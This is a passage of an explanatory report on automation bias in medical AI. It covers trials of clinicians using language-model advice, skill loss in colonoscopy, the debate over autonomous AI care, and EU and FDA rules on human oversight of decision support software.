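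The tool did not clearly reduce treatment failure, perhaps partly because officers ignored sound advice. But the failure rate was only 2 percent, so there was little room for improvement. Some officers may have had good reasons for ignoring the advice that were not in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

The contrast with Qazi's first trial partly reflects what each study could detect. Planting errors in half the advice gives physicians many chances to rely on it too much, whereas nearly all the advice in Kenya was sound, so most mistakes about reliance would be rejections of good advice. Both problems can occur with the same technology, so telling clinicians in general to trust language models more, or less, would be wrong for many of them.

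These results also lag behind the technology. The consultation study and the Kenyan trial appeared in 2026, but both used GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025. Newer models may make fewer errors, but doctors won't necessarily catch more of those that remain, because people tend to check a machine less when it seldom fails.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators would lose the skills they needed to take over from a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began using AI routinely. Sánchez reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

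The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so the patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs confirmation. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. A doctor used to software that outlines each growth might search less carefully on a day without it, and recover quickly once she knows she has to find the growths herself.

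AI can still be worth using in colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A decline in doctors' unassisted performance matters to patients mainly when the system is down, when a doctor moves to a clinic without it, and when she has to notice what it has missed. Trainees may face a greater risk because they might never learn to find adenomas unaided.

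The same thing may not happen with language models, because spotting a growth on a moving image is very different from working out why a patient is tired. But if physicians do reason less well after years of consulting a model, they will also become worse at supervising it.

### The argument for AI without a supervising physician

Some people see this as a reason to remove the supervisor. In August 2026, the *JAMA* opinion piece *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argued that in tasks that depend on reasoning, AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI. Its authors include the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs a health technology company, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

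Their argument has three main steps:

1. Generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who depend on it lose skill.
3. Once AI is consistently better than people at a task, a person who corrects it will tend to make the results worse.

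They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030.

The third step is plausible because a supervisor can't always tell which answers are correct, so she will sometimes overturn a right one. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A physician corrects half of its 100 errors but overturns 5 percent of its correct answers, so she gains 50 cases and loses 45, and the number of correct answers rises to 905. If a better system is right in 980 cases, the same physician, working at the same rates, corrects 10 errors but overturns 49 correct answers, and the number of correct answers falls to 941.

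Goh and colleagues' trial fits this argument, because GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who had access to it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict a basic assumption of medical informatics, that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. But in Cusacovich and colleagues' study, the assisted doctors and the assistant alone did not differ significantly. The argument also treats all errors as equal. If the ten errors the physician caught were missed heart attacks, and the 49 answers she overturned led only to an extra blood test, her review would be worth keeping.

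The first step has weaker support than its proponents suggest. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarises studies in which models match or outperform clinicians, but notes that most use simulated or written cases and do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that improving a measurable step, such as choosing a test, does not always help patients. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but treatment failure did not clearly fall. That trial tested AI as an assistant whose advice officers often ignored, so it can't show what AI would have achieved alone, but it does show why a high score on diagnosis is not enough to establish that patients benefit.

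The American Medical Association also rejects the argument. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the association's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anybody with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also doubts that doing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. He is right that doctors do much more than diagnose, but the authors limit their claim to five tasks, and a patient might reasonably want AI to make the diagnosis and a doctor to discuss it with her. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the association represents physicians and two of the authors invest in or run technology companies.

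Some evidence supports using autonomous AI for narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a system that screens for eye disease without a specialist's review. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. A hospital can compare those figures with its own specialists' record, but open-ended consultations have no equivalent measure yet. Autonomous AI also faces practical obstacles. Epocrates, a medical reference service, points out that insurers have no category for care without a clinician and that liability rules assume one is in charge.

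### European and American rules on automation bias

For now, regulators mostly treat human review as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices, to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

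These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Requiring awareness is reasonable, but there is little evidence that it is enough. Qazi's physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but deliberate errors in that output still lowered their scores. Warning Skitka's students in advance reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors its overseers must catch, so a manufacturer could add a warning and an override button without knowing whether anyone would act on either.

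In the United States, Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), explains in its latest guidance, issued on 29 January, that software must meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
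- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that marks tumours on mammograms remains a medical device. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results may not be one, even if it sometimes suggests only one diagnosis.

The FDA has changed how its guidance deals with automation bias. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January and replaced that version three weeks later. The 2022 guidance discussed automation bias and urgent decisions under the third condition for exemption from regulation, which software for urgent decisions automatically failed. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* notes that the FDA removed this discussion and concludes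 that more software can now escape regulation. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* points out that urgency still counts under the fourth condition, because clinicians with little time are more likely to rely on the software. Both are right, because the FDA now considers urgency case by case instead of automatically denying the exemption to software for urgent decisions.

In one of its examples, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from details such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency will regulate it as a device. The distinction makes sense because a doctor can check a long-term estimate before the next appointment but may have to act on an urgent one immediately.

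The fourth condition is harder to defend on the evidence. It assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so and notice if it is wrong. Most of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment apparently did not, and Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists repeated about 30 percent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses after reading its reasoning. Clinicians need access to the reasons to review a recommendation independently, but they may still miss errors when they have it.

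In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA suggests assessing generative AI devices, which produce text or images, partly the way medical schools assess physicians, first with tests and then in clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that a device's risk rating would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm its errors could cause. The discussion paper is not formal guidance and proposes no change in policy, and the FDA is accepting comments until 19 October. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that tools for patients may need stricter controls, because people without medical training are less able to recognise errors.

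### Testing the reviewer as well as the machine

The trials do not support the assumption that review by any clinician makes AI output safe, but they do not show that review is useless either. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, when GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, radiologists gave a different answer about 70 percent of the time, though their answer was not always correct. Whether review helps depends on how many errors clinicians correct and how many correct answers they overturn, and regulators could ask manufacturers to measure both.

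Such a test would give the intended users realistic cases, some with wrong advice, in the time they would normally have. A comparison group would work without AI, as in Cusacovich and colleagues' study. For a language model, the wrong advice should include missing diagnoses as well as false statements, and the model's own mistakes as well as ones researchers insert. If reviewers corrected few of the errors, the manufacturer could not fairly present their signature as a safeguard. The hospital might then have to give reviewers more time, restrict the system to easier cases or wait for a more accurate one.
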